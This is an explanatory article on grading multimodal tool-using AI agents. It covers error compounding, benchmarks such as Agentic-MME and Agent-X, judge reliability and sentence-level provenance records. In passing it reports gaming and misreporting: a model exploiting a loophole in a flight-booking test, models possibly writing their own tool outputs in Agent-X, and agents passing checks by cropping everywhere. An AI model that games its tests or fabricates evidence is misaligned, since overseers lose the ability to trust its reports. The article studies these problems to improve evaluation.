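A later step can expose an error only if it brings in other evidence about the same fact. Here the agent could search for the bridge's opening date or, if it still has the photo, crop the plaque and read it again at a larger size. Repeating the OCR call on the same photo is a weaker check, because the blur that made a 3 look like an 8 is still there.

The effect of a misread name depends on what the search finds. If OCR returns "R. VERN" and no such engineer exists, the search will probably come back empty, which gives the agent a reason to return to the plaque. If there was a real R. Vern, born in 1805, the run continues with no sign of an error.

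Even when a later result exposes an error, the model may not correct it. Huang and colleagues collected runs in which a later tool result contradicted a wrong guess in the model's early reasoning, then asked the models to choose an answer. Given the full history, Qwen3-VL-8B repeated the wrong guess in 36.36% of cases and Qwen3-VL-30B in 45.45%. With SPARE, the rates fell to 9.09% and 18.18%. Deleting one passage at random helped less. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 11 cases, in which the improvement would be three answers per model. When the models wrote their answers freely instead of choosing, SPARE did not change their accuracy.

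### Four steps at 90% each

If each of four steps is right 90% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With ten steps, it is about 35%. For all four to be right 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 97.4% of the time.

The assumption of independence is rarely true. The exact formula is:

P(all right) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

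The chance that all four steps in a chain are right is P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3). P(2 | 1) is the chance that step 2 is right when step 1 was right, and each later term likewise assumes that all earlier steps were right. If all four terms are 90%, the result is 66%. Measuring each tool's average accuracy gives different numbers, because one cause can make several steps fail together.

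A blurred photo can spoil both the description and the OCR. Suppose a chain has four steps, each right 99% of the time on clear photos and 81% of the time on blurred ones, and half the photos are blurred. Each step averages 90%, but the whole chain is right for 96% of the clear photos and 43% of the blurred ones, an average of 70%. With the same 90% average per step, the chain's accuracy could be anywhere from 60%, if no two steps ever failed on the same question, to 90%, if all four always failed on the same questions.

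The chance of a correct answer is also different, because a wrong description in step 1 might not affect the answer, and two errors can occasionally cancel out. This happened when a misread date and the wrong R. Venn still gave the correct answer, 38.

Rechecking can considerably improve a chain's success rate. Suppose a check catches half of all wrong results, and the agent repeats each step that fails the check, with a 90% chance of getting it right. Each step's success rate becomes 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.945, and the chain's becomes about 80%. If the check caught every wrong result, the chain's success rate would reach 96%.

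Real checks also reject some correct results. If the check in the first example wrongly rejected 10% of them, and the agent repeated those steps too, the chain's accuracy would fall back to about 77%. A bigger problem is that the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. If it always does, the check lets the agent detect errors but doesn't make it more accurate.

### Misread images in everyday tasks

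*AgentVista*, from March 2026, shows that real attempts are far from independent. Its 209 tasks use photos, screenshots and diagrams from everyday situations. In one, the agent has to match the flooring in several photos, find the product's specifications online and work out what a room would cost. The researchers started with more than 300,000 images, kept only tasks that needed at least two kinds of tool, and removed those that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without tools. The agents had up to 30 turns to search for text and images, open web pages and run code, including code that crops or measures an image.

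Gemini 3 Flash answered 21.05% of the tasks correctly with one attempt each. With 16 attempts, it got at least one right on 51.67% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 98% expected if it had the same chance on every task and its attempts failed independently. The model therefore often failed the same task repeatedly. When it also had to pick the best of its 16 attempts, it scored only 30.62%, because it frequently chose a wrong answer after producing a correct one.

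The best model in the March test, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 27.27%. Removing tools affected it differently from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Tools | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.27% | 17.70% |
| Search only | 26.32% | 13.40% |
| Image processing only | 20.10% | 17.22% |
| None | 18.18% | 13.40% |

Most of Gemini's gain came from search, and most of Claude's came from image processing. The researchers attribute this to Gemini's existing ability to pick out reliable clues from the pictures. Some of the gaps are tiny, however. Claude's score with all tools is just one task, or almost half a percentage point, above its score with image processing alone.

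The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash label the failures of four models. The most common label for all four was visual misidentification (mistaking what is in the image), followed by invented knowledge. Misidentification often led to a search for the wrong thing and then to further unreliable steps. The agents could often zoom in on the right area but still misread a blurred or subtle detail. Each failure got one label, so the labels can't show whether the agent would have succeeded with a correct reading.

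*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, August 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that use simulated phone apps. The test has 511 tools and 258 scenarios, in which a user sends several pictures and sometimes changes the request. Claude 4.5 Opus completed 48.8% of the scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.1%. In 70 of Opus's 132 failures (53%), the agent carried out the right sequence of actions but used wrong information. It had misidentified an object in 29 of these cases and misread fine text in 16.

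Smaller models failed earlier in the process. With Qwen 3.5-4B, 51% of failures came from not planning or carrying out the main task. With the 27B version, that share fell to 30%, and wrong information became the most common cause at 51%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis rests on a judge model's marks, not a controlled experiment. A cleaner test would give the agent correct readings of the images and count how many failures disappeared.

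The success rate was nearly 20 percentage points lower when the user sent all the images at the start instead of over the course of the conversation. Ma and colleagues point out that when the images come first, later requests may refer to a picture from dozens of tool calls ago. That fits with textual debt, though the test did not vary the amount of text separately. For Claude 4.5 Opus, tasks that combined information from several pictures were nearly twice as hard as chains in which each lookup led to the next, so a long sequence is not always the hardest part.

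A typical reference solution in VisSearch-Bench takes 17 steps. In the November 2026 results, the open model Kimi-K3 led with 26.47% when it could search in a loop, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 25.49%. No model exceeded 6.37% without tools. The test did not include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable.

Wu and colleagues also scored the separate findings that each question requires. GPT-5.5 got an average of 49.52% of these right, almost twice its score for complete answers. The gap was widest on questions about a whole set of objects, where one misidentified object makes the complete answer wrong. On these questions, GPT-5.5 got 44.10% of the findings right but only 8.82% of the complete answers.

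### When agents turn pictures into text themselves

Agents using newer models still pass text between steps when they don't need to. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tend to convert files to plain text or run OCR on them, even when the model could read the images directly. The paper describes Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, which Doshi and Caine (2026) announced on 10 November 2026 in *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark*. Its 200 professional tasks average 7.3 files each, including floor plans, circuit diagrams and medical scans, and the agent usually has to produce a finished file, such as a report or spreadsheet.

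One experiment measured how much direct viewing matters by removing the image-viewing tool from Gemini 4 Carbon. The model's score on the harder grading criteria fell by about 5.9 percentage points, and it used 1.28 times as many turns. It used code in place of the missing tool, which worked to some extent on clean drawings but failed on photographs and medical images. Removing the tool made no difference to the score on GDPval, an older set of office tasks for which text was evidently enough.

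With the image viewer, Claude Fable 5.2 met 56.6% of the harder criteria by weight and Gemini 4 Carbon 54.3%. *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, which runs the public leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 5.5 third with 53%. These scores include credit for partly finished work, so they are not comparable with VisSearch-Bench's percentages, which count only complete answers.

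Of the 14,284 grading criteria, 29.5% list earlier criteria that they build on. In one sample task, the agent has to trace staff movements between 15 departments across two charts and then rank the departments, so misreading a chart can also make the ranking wrong. The grader marks each criterion separately, so the agent can lose points several times for a single misreading.

Extra tool calls to inspect an image do not reliably prevent misreadings. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) covers 161 questions about scientific images, with three attempts at each. In the results of 6 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led, answering 103 questions (64%) correctly on all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as Sol.

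## Checking whether each step was done correctly

A check of step correctness has to answer three separate questions:

- Did the agent call the right kind of tool?
- Did the call return the evidence the task needed?
- Did the agent read the result correctly?

Suppose the plaque in the bridge photo is too small to read, so the agent needs to crop it. If the agent searches the web for old bridges instead, it has used the wrong kind of tool. If it crops a shop sign next to the plaque, it has used the right tool but still lacks the evidence it needs. If it crops the plaque but misreads 1839 as 1889, only the reading is wrong. Each mistake needs a different fix. For example, a better cropping tool won't help an agent that never crops. Wrong tool arguments usually show up as missing evidence, because the wrong coordinates produce a crop of the wrong thing.

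Grading only the final answer, as *AgentVista* does, doesn't show which of these mistakes the agent made. *WeAgent-MMSearch* includes VisTarget-Bench, a set of 150 tasks that separates finding an image from using it. Each task has a hidden target image, and the agent has to name the image that supports its answer. If it names the target but answers wrongly, it found the right image and then misread or misused it. If it names another image, the problem probably came earlier.

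### The tasks in Agentic-MME

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-MME*, grade the steps as well as the answer. Their 418 tasks come with reference paths, which are solutions that people wrote out step by step. The agent has 13 image operations, such as cropping, rotating and adjusting contrast, and four web tools. The tasks have three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Share of tasks | Tool calls in the reference path | Checkpoints per task |
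|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | 1.21 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 32.1% | 2.42 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 19.4% | 4.07 | 6.67 |

A Level 1 task needs one image operation, such as reading the first line on a small blackboard. Level 2 tasks take several steps in a fairly linear sequence. In one, the agent counts clipboards, ceiling lights and radiator panels in different parts of a photo and combines the numbers. Many Level 3 tasks require the agent to go back and forth between the image and the web. One shows a petrol station with an estate agent's sign in the background. The agent has to read the firm's name, find out when it was founded (1952), look up the average US petrol price for that year ($0.27) and subtract it from the price on display ($2.89).

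The tasks took more than ten hours of human work each. The procedure was as follows:

1. An annotator asked a strong model, such as Gemini 3 Pro, to describe an image, and looked for details that it missed or made up.
2. The annotator used tools to bring out one of those details and checked that the model could now see it.
3. The annotator wrote a question about the detail and recorded the reference path, with the purpose, tool and expected result of every step.
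4. At least two other people tried the task without seeing the path. The team dropped any task on which disagreement remained.
5. The researchers gave a strong model the correct intermediate results and kept the task only if the model then reached the right answer.

Wei and colleagues count over 2,000 checkpoints in these paths, although the averages in the table imply about 1,750.

### How the checkpoints work

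Each checkpoint covers either search or images. Software logs every call and image, so all grading can happen after the run.

On the search axis, a judge model (GPT-4o-mini in the main tests) receives the agent's queries, a summary of the results and the answer that the search should have found. It grades the search mainly on whether the results contain that answer, and accepts loosely worded queries. In the bridge example, the query "Venn bridge builder born" would pass if the results contained 2 March 1801, but without that date the search would fail however well the query was worded.

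Wei and colleagues use two scores for the visual axis. V_tool is the share of checkpoints at which the agent started the required image operation at the right step. V_true is the share at which an image the agent produced contains the evidence. To measure V_true, the judge receives only that image and a narrow question, such as what year is on the plaque, and its answer has to match the expected one. This check borrows from CodeV, a training method that checks whether a crop contains its target.

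An agent that makes several crops passes if at least one is good. Wei and colleagues reason that the agent has seen the evidence because all the images stay in its history. The rule still makes it easy for an agent that crops almost everywhere to pass.

No checkpoint tests whether the agent read a good crop correctly. Reading errors show up only when software compares the final answer with an accepted form, or in a later analysis of failed runs.

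### Results by level

Wei and colleagues tested each model with two interfaces. In function-call mode, the model requests image operations from a fixed list. In code mode, it writes Python to edit the image but still calls the search tools as functions. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| | Overall | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 82.3 |
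| Gemini 3 Pro, function calls | 56.3 | 70.6 | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, code | 49.5 | 64.8 | 41.8 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no tools | 30.2 | 42.9 | 24.6 | 7.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 11 models that used tools, with 56.3% overall and 33.3% on Level 3. The paper's abstract gives 23.0% for Level 3, but that figure comes from a different mode than the overall score. The *Agentic-MME* website lists the 33.3% figure. The site's leaderboard repeats the paper's results from April 2026, so it has no scores for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, and the gap to human performance may be much smaller by now.

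Some of Gemini 3 Pro's large gain from tools probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Annotators wrote the questions around details that a model like Gemini 3 Pro had missed, which lowers that model's score without tools. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.8% without tools, almost ten points more than Pro.

All 11 models had higher overall accuracy with function calls than with code. Wei and colleagues suggest that code gives a model more chances to make mistakes, such as in library imports and file handling. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most. At Level 1, it started the required image operation at 7.6% of checkpoints in code mode and 79.0% in function-call mode. But its overall accuracy rose only from 31.2% to 35.0%, so getting the model to use the tools removed only a small share of its errors.

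### Calling a tool and obtaining the evidence

Many agents called the right visual tool and got an image without the evidence in it:

| Model | Mode | Level | Right tool called (V_tool) | Evidence in an image (V_true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Function calls | 1 | 77.9% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Function calls | 3 | 87.5% | 28.8% |
| Thyme-RL | Code | 1 | 63.3% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Code | 1 | 66.4% | 9.7% |
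| Qwen3-VL-235B | Function calls | 3 | 48.8% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Code | 1 | 7.6% | 21.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro called the right tool more often on the harder Level 3 tasks than on Level 1 tasks, but it obtained the evidence less often. Counting only tool calls would have made its work on the harder tasks look better.

Qwen3-VL-235B had the evidence in an image about as often as it made the expected call, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that it sets its tool arguments reliably. But GPT-5.2 had the evidence in an image almost three times as often as it made the expected call. That would be impossible if every passing image had to come from that call, so an image from some other step can probably pass. The two percentages may therefore cover different checkpoints, and dividing one by the other doesn't give a success rate for calls.

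### Counting unnecessary calls

Agentic-MME also compares the number of calls with the number in the human path. The measure, Overthink, is:

Overthink = max(0, agent calls − human calls) / (human calls + 1)

The score is the number of calls the agent makes beyond the human count, divided by the human count plus 1. Adding 1 prevents division by zero when the human path has no calls. Only calls that produce a new result count. If the agent makes 5 calls and the human path has 2, the score is (5 − 2) / (2 + 1) = 1. It would be 0 if the agent made 2 calls or fewer.

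The human paths average 2.15 calls. Some of the published scores do not follow the formula, and for three models they are the agent's average number of calls divided by 2.15. The last column of this table, for function-call mode, applies the formula to every model's average number of calls.

| Model | Accuracy | Calls per task | Published Overthink | Overthink by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
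| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 2.98 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 34.9% | 3.31 | 1.54 | 0.37 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 44.0% | 4.48 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3% | 4.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 47.1% | 5.24 | 2.44 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.7% | 7.22 | 3.36 | 1.61 |

The correction changes how the models rank. Qwen3-VL-235B looks far more wasteful than Gemini 3 Pro in the published figures, but it made fewer calls. The finding that extra calls don't guarantee accuracy still holds, since GPT-5-mini made the most calls and scored well below Gemini 3 Pro.

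Averaging calls across tasks also hides waste. Suppose the human path has 2 calls on each of two tasks, and an agent makes none on one task and 4 on the other. The agent averages 2 calls, so its Overthink is 0. Scoring each task separately gives 0 and 0.67, an average of 0.33. Wei and colleagues report an Overthink of 0 for DeepEyesV2, which averaged just under two calls, but it may still have repeated calls on some tasks.

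A higher call count isn't always wasteful. In the bridge run, an agent that crops the plaque to recheck the date would make five calls instead of four and score 0.2, even if the extra call caught a misread digit.

The human path isn't necessarily the shortest one. *DetourBench* (2026), a test of interactive agents, uses the exact minimum number of actions that any permitted route needs for each task. Every model solved eight of the 25 tasks on every attempt, but the models still differed in how many actions they took. The minimum assumes full knowledge of the task, whereas an agent may have to explore before it knows where to go. Nobody could realistically calculate such a minimum for a question that involves the open web.

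### Restricted tools and step-by-step hints

To find out what the tasks require, Wei and colleagues tested models with different sets of tools. Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.8% with no tools, 47.6% with only image tools, 46.7% with only search and 52.2% with both. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 31.9%, 36.9%, 37.1% and 42.9% under the same four conditions.

The paper argues that at Level 3, using image tools and search together improves scores by more than the sum of their separate gains. For Qwen3-VL-235B, image tools alone lowered the score from 7.4% to 6.3%, search alone raised it to 11.1%, and both together raised it to 19.2%. But the paper's main results give the same model 10.1% at Level 3 with all its tools, which would make the combined gain about equal to the sum of the separate ones. Gemini 3 Flash gained 12.0 points from using both, compared with 10.5 from adding the separate gains, a difference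 of about one task. The claim may be true, but these results hardly support it.

A second experiment gave the models help from the reference path, with words that might reveal the answer masked:

| Help | Gemini 3 Flash | Flash, Level 3 | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 27.2% | 42.9% | 19.2% |
| Correct crops and other images | 58.4% | 36.3% | 49.4% | 13.8% |
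| Images and a description of each step | 76.2% | 51.3% | 72.8% | 46.9% |

The correct images added about six points overall, and the descriptions added roughly another 18 for Flash and 23 for Qwen. The models evidently had more trouble deciding what to do next than doing it, although the descriptions also told them which part of the picture mattered. Even with the correct images and descriptions, both models failed about half of the Level 3 tasks.

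### Types of error and agreement between judges

Wei and colleagues sorted the failed runs of five models into seven types. For Gemini 3 Pro, averaged over both modes, the shares were:

- no visual tool when the task required one: 31.5%
- redundant calls that derailed the run: 27.9%
- an image without the required evidence: 27.0%
- faulty code or invalid arguments: 6.0%
- a poor search query: 5.5%
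- a misread image, although the evidence was in it: 1.4%
- no search when the task required one: 0.7%

In all five models, misreading a good image accounted for at most 2.5% of failures, but in AgentVista, mistaking what is in the picture was the most common error. The difference probably comes from how Wei and colleagues selected and labelled their data. They kept only tasks that a strong model could solve once it had the right intermediate results, which removed many pictures that are hard to read. They also gave each failed run a single label, for the earliest or most consequential mistake, so reading errors often go uncounted in runs that also had a bad crop. This labelling may also explain why search errors look rare, even though Gemini 3 Pro passed only 29.0% of the search checkpoints in function-call mode.

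The choice of judge made little difference to the total scores. When three judge models and human experts graded Gemini 3 Pro's runs in function-call mode, search scores ranged from 28.4% to 29.6% and visual scores from 63.3% to 65.6%, with the experts' scores inside both ranges. However, the comparison covers only one model, and two judges can reach the same total while disagreeing about many individual checkpoints.

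### Agent-X

The choice of judge mattered much more in *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025). Its 828 tasks use 716 images and 112 videos, from street scenes and sports to surveillance footage and mathematics problems. The agent has 14 tools, and a typical reference solution has about three steps. GPT-4o drafted the questions and reference solutions, and people then revised them.

Three of the scores apply to single steps. Grounding measures whether the agent refers to the right objects, regions and attributes. Tool precision measures whether it picks the correct tool, and tool accuracy measures whether it uses the tool with suitable inputs and outputs. Four more scores cover the logical consistency, use of context, factual accuracy and completeness of the reasoning as a whole. The remaining scores cover the final answer and the overall set of tools.

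With GPT-4o as the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest share of correct final answers (45%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (40%) and GPT-4o (37%). The abstract describes these results as less than 50% "full-chain success", but the score covers only the final answer. Of the 559 errors the researchers counted for o4-mini, 86% were format errors (invalid arguments, several calls in one step or an answer in the wrong form).

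Ashraf and colleagues also had another model, Qwen-14B, and human graders score the runs, and they report consistent rankings. Their own tables disagree:

| Judge | Model graded | Grounding | Tool precision | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-14B | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
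| People | GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

All the judges preferred Gemini's final answers. GPT-4o ranked itself first on grounding and tool choice, while Qwen-14B and the human graders scored Gemini well ahead. The human scores cover only 50 tasks, according to the table, so they aren't directly comparable with the others, but the reversal is too large to ignore. A model that helps write the reference solutions shouldn't also be the main judge of its own runs.

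It is also unclear whether the tools ran. Ashraf and colleagues describe software that executes each call, but their published prompt includes an instruction for the model to provide the tool's output itself. If the models wrote their own tool results, the step scores measure how plausible a plan looks, not whether a call returned the evidence.

### A correct route that nobody foresaw

Both benchmarks compare a run with a path somebody wrote in advance. *DynSTEER* (2026) objects that many tasks have several valid solutions, so matching against a single path penalises the others.

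In the reference path for the bridge question, the agent crops the plaque, reads it and searches for Venn's date of birth. Another agent runs an image search on the whole photo and finds a local history page about the bridge that quotes the full inscription and gives this R. Venn's date of birth as 2 March 1801. The agent answers 38. It never cropped anything, so it fails both visual checkpoints and passes only the one for search. Yet its evidence is better than the reference path's, because the page connects this particular Venn to the bridge.

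The same route would be invalid if the page named the bridge's engineer but didn't quote the plaque, because the agent would then be assuming that the plaque names the same person. The answer might still be 38, so a grader can't accept every unusual route that ends in the right answer.

The problem also occurs in real benchmark tasks. In one of Agentic-MME's sample tasks, about an ice hockey match, the reference path includes counting 16 players on the arena's big screen, but the final calculation, 2 × 12 = 24, doesn't use that number. In the petrol station task, the path includes an image search to confirm a name that was already clear in the crop. An agent could skip either step and still reach the right answer, but it would lose credit.

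The scores also suggest that models often reach right answers without producing the expected evidence. At Level 1, Gemini 3 Pro answered 70.6% of tasks correctly in function-call mode, but it passed only 43.2% of the visual evidence checkpoints. Some of those answers probably came from the original photo, since the model got 42.9% right without tools. Others may have come from usable crops that the judge failed to read. In Agent-X, o4-mini gave the most correct answers according to the GPT-4o judge but matched the correct tool at only 32% of steps, compared with 47% for GPT-4o.

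Some grading methods are stricter still. *AgroTools* (2026), a set of agricultural tasks, has a mode that gives the model the correct history up to some point and compares its next step with the reference tool and arguments. This keeps an early mistake from lowering the scores for later steps, but it gives no credit for taking a different route. The grading instructions in *CanvasAgent* (2026), which covers image creation and editing, allow tools in any order but give zero to every run with a single call, even if the picture looks good, on the grounds that such a run includes no checking. This rule also gives zero to an agent that correctly completes a simple edit in one call.

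### Ways to grade an unforeseen route

One option is to treat the reference as one possible path, as *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) does. It instructs the judge to accept other tools or orders that complete the task, but to penalise missing steps and unsupported conclusions. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly advises developers of coding agents to avoid a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks and let a judge model assess whether the steps solved the problem. This approach depends more heavily on the judge, which Agent-X shows can be a serious weakness.

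Another option is to combine the path with the outcome. *EnvFactory* (2026) trains agents on tasks that change a database, and rewards them with:

R = α × R_path + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

R_path measures how closely the run matches the reference calls, R_state measures whether the database ends up in the right state, P_length penalises long runs, and α and γ set the weights. Suppose α is 0.5, there is no length penalty, and a valid but unusual run matches a quarter of the reference path. Its reward is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625, while a run that follows the path gets 1. The unusual run is still penalised for leaving the path, but less than if the reward depended on R_path alone. For a question about a photo, the final answer would have to replace the database.

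Outcome checks can be too narrow as well. *Agent Evals Are Living System Tests*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but got a better result for the customer.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, consider it far too expensive to have annotators write down every valid path. Their method, TRACE, needs no reference. It collects what the agent has learned so far in an "evidence bank" and uses it to assess later steps for efficiency, invented information and the ability to adapt. They tested it on runs with known flaws and report accurate grading even with small open models. The history-page route would score well under this approach. A run that misreads the plaque might also score well, because the wrong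 date would go into the bank as evidence. Someone with a reference answer for the plaque would notice the error at once.

As a compromise, Agentic-MME's visual checkpoints could work like its search axis, which already accepts almost any reasonable query that finds the right information. For the bridge question, the grader would look for three facts anywhere in the tool results: the plaque names R. Venn, the bridge opened on 9 May 1839, and this Venn was born on 2 March 1801. The run with the history page would pass, while the runs that assumed the name on the plaque or misread the date would fail. Annotators would still miss some valid routes, such as a run that found a page giving Venn's age at the opening but no date of birth. A person would therefore need to review runs that have the right answer but lack an expected fact, and add any valid alternatives to the list.

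## Linking each sentence of the answer to a tool result

Even when every step of a run is correct, the list of calls doesn't show which result supports which sentence of the answer. The list for the bridge run would look the same if Venn's date of birth had come from the model's training data instead of the search result.

A widely used test of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). The system has to point to specific parts of its sources, P, for a sentence s. P supports s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". The paper's main example is also a question about age. A paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. It supports the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although it doesn't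 include his age, because the test lets the reader do arithmetic.

The reader can also use background knowledge, which makes some cases hard to judge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists three films with lengths of 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The source supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that these three films make up the trilogy. In the bridge run, the reader has to assume that the R. Venn in the search result is the one on the plaque.

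A tool result can support a false sentence. For example, if OCR misreads the opening date on a bridge's plaque as 1889, its result supports the false sentence "The bridge opened in 1889".

### TRACER's record for each sentence

Yu and colleagues designed TRACER, from May 2026, to make an agent name the support for each sentence as it writes the answer. Every sentence comes with a provenance record, a structured note with one or more entries. An entry has three parts:

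- an identifier for the tool call, made of the tool's name and a number
- an exact piece of text from that call's result
- the relation between the text and the sentence, which is quotation, compression or inference

TRACER's answers explain themselves in a few sentences, so the bridge answer would be longer than before. Its record could look like this:

| Sentence | Call | Evidence | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
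| The plaque names R. Venn as the engineer and dates the opening to 9 May 1839. | OCR_2 | "R. VENN, ENGINEER. OPENED 9 MAY 1839" | Quotation |
| Venn was born on 2 March 1801. | Search_3 | "R. Venn, civil engineer, born 2 March 1801" | Quotation |
| Venn was therefore 38 when the bridge opened. | Calculator_4 | "38" | Inference |

No entry cites the description, so an auditor can see at once that the T1 call was redundant. The last entry is the weakest because the number 38 alone gives a reader no reason to connect it with Venn. The format allows more entries for that sentence, and a careful record would add the two dates. But the example records Yu and colleagues used to train TRACER average only 1.07 entries per sentence.

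The format works better for text than for images, because the evidence must match part of the tool's output character by character, and a cropped image has no character string to match. The user's photo is not a tool result either, so a model that reads the plaque directly from the photo must still cite a tool result for that sentence.

### The three relations

The relations come from Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, who traced the sentences of summaries and long answers back to their source documents. Yu and colleagues define them as follows:

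- Quotation repeats what the result states, with little change. OCR returns "Yamaha", and the sentence reports that the visible text reads "Yamaha".
- Compression shortens a longer result without new reasoning. A description lists many details of a picture, and the sentence mentions only a Yamaha motorcycle.
- Inference combines, compares or calculates from one or more pieces of evidence, as in the sentence about Venn's age.

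An auditor can use the label to estimate how much work a sentence will take to check. A quotation only has to be compared with its source text, but to check an inference the auditor has to redo the reasoning. In TRACER's example records, 66.5% of the entries are quotations, 23% inferences and 10.5% compressions. Most quotations cite image descriptions or OCR, and most inferences cite search results or the calculator.

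*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested text-only models on a similar task and found that they handled the quotation relation much better than compression or inference. GPT-5 produced validly formatted records 99.85% of the time, but its F1 score for the content was only 17.88 out of 100. (F1 combines precision, the share of a model's entries that are correct, with recall, the share of the reference entries that it finds.) One typical mistake was to cite the right passage but label it with the wrong relation.

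People also disagree about the labels. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 when annotators identified the source sentences a text came from, but from 0.49 to 0.62 when they labeled the relation between the text and those sentences.

TROVE had a fourth label, "others", for cases such as contradiction. Wei and colleagues dropped it as rare and vague. TRACER also omits it, although its published instructions still call for a choice "of four" before listing three. The omission matters when a tool is wrong. If OCR returns 1889 but the model can see 1839 in the photo, a sentence that corrects the date contradicts the OCR result, and none of the three relations describes a contradiction.

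### Four checks on a record

Yu and colleagues check four things:

1. **Format.** The record has to be readable by software, with no missing fields or unknown relations.
2. **Existence of the call.** The identifier has to match a call in the run. An entry for OCR_7 fails if the run has only four calls.
3. **Authenticity of the evidence.** The text has to come from that call's result. "Born 2 March 1810" fails because the search returned 1801.
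4. **Fit of the relation.** The evidence and the relation have to make sense for the sentence. It would be wrong to label Venn's age a quotation of "born 2 March 1801".

Ordinary software can do the first three checks exactly because they only require matching, while the fourth requires judgement. In the published instructions, however, a judge model handles everything after the format check.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of check completely. Its system gives each claim a "receipt" that ties together the claim's position in the answer, the cited passage, the log of the run up to that point and the version of the source. The receipt uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a text that change if the text is altered. In a test of 1,280 substitutions, such as attaching a valid citation to a different claim or run, the software caught 1,275.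 Receipts caught 99% of claims moved from elsewhere, while an ordinary citation with a separate log caught only 18%. The method assumes that the logging software records the run faithfully.

Exact matching cannot show that the cited text supports a claim, though. Hu and colleagues also tried a simple rule that accepts a claim if it shares enough words with the cited text. The rule accepted all 16 claims they had written to fool it.

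Genuine quotations often support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. Most of Opus's quotations supported part of the claim, and better ones were usually available. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for new quotations, the share of Opus's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%. In the bridge record, "R. VENN, ENGINEER" is a genuine quotation but would only partly support the first sentence, because it leaves out the opening date.

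### Two ways to number a call

The second check also has a problem, because the two sets of instructions that Yu and colleagues published number the tool calls differently. The instructions for the model that writes example records number each call by its position in the whole run, while those for the judge number it by how many times the agent has called that particular tool.

| Call in the bridge run | Writer's identifier | Judge's identifier |
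|---|---|---|
| Image description | ImageDescription_1 | ImageDescription_1 |
| Text reading | OCR_2 | OCR_1 |
| Search | Search_3 | Search_1 |
| Calculator | Calculator_4 | Calculator_1 |

A judge that followed its instructions exactly would reject all three entries in the bridge record, because the run has no second text reading, third search or fourth calculation.

The mismatch is harder to notice when an agent uses the same tool twice. Suppose it describes the photo, reads the plaque, and then reads it again from a sharper picture. The writer would call the two readings OCR_2 and OCR_3, but the judge would call them OCR_1 and OCR_2. The label "OCR_2" is valid in both systems, but it refers to the first reading in the writer's and the second in the judge's. If the first reading gave 1889 and the second 1839, the judge could check the wrong result and conclude that the model had made up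 its evidence. If both gave 1839, the entry would pass, but an auditor could trace it to the wrong picture.

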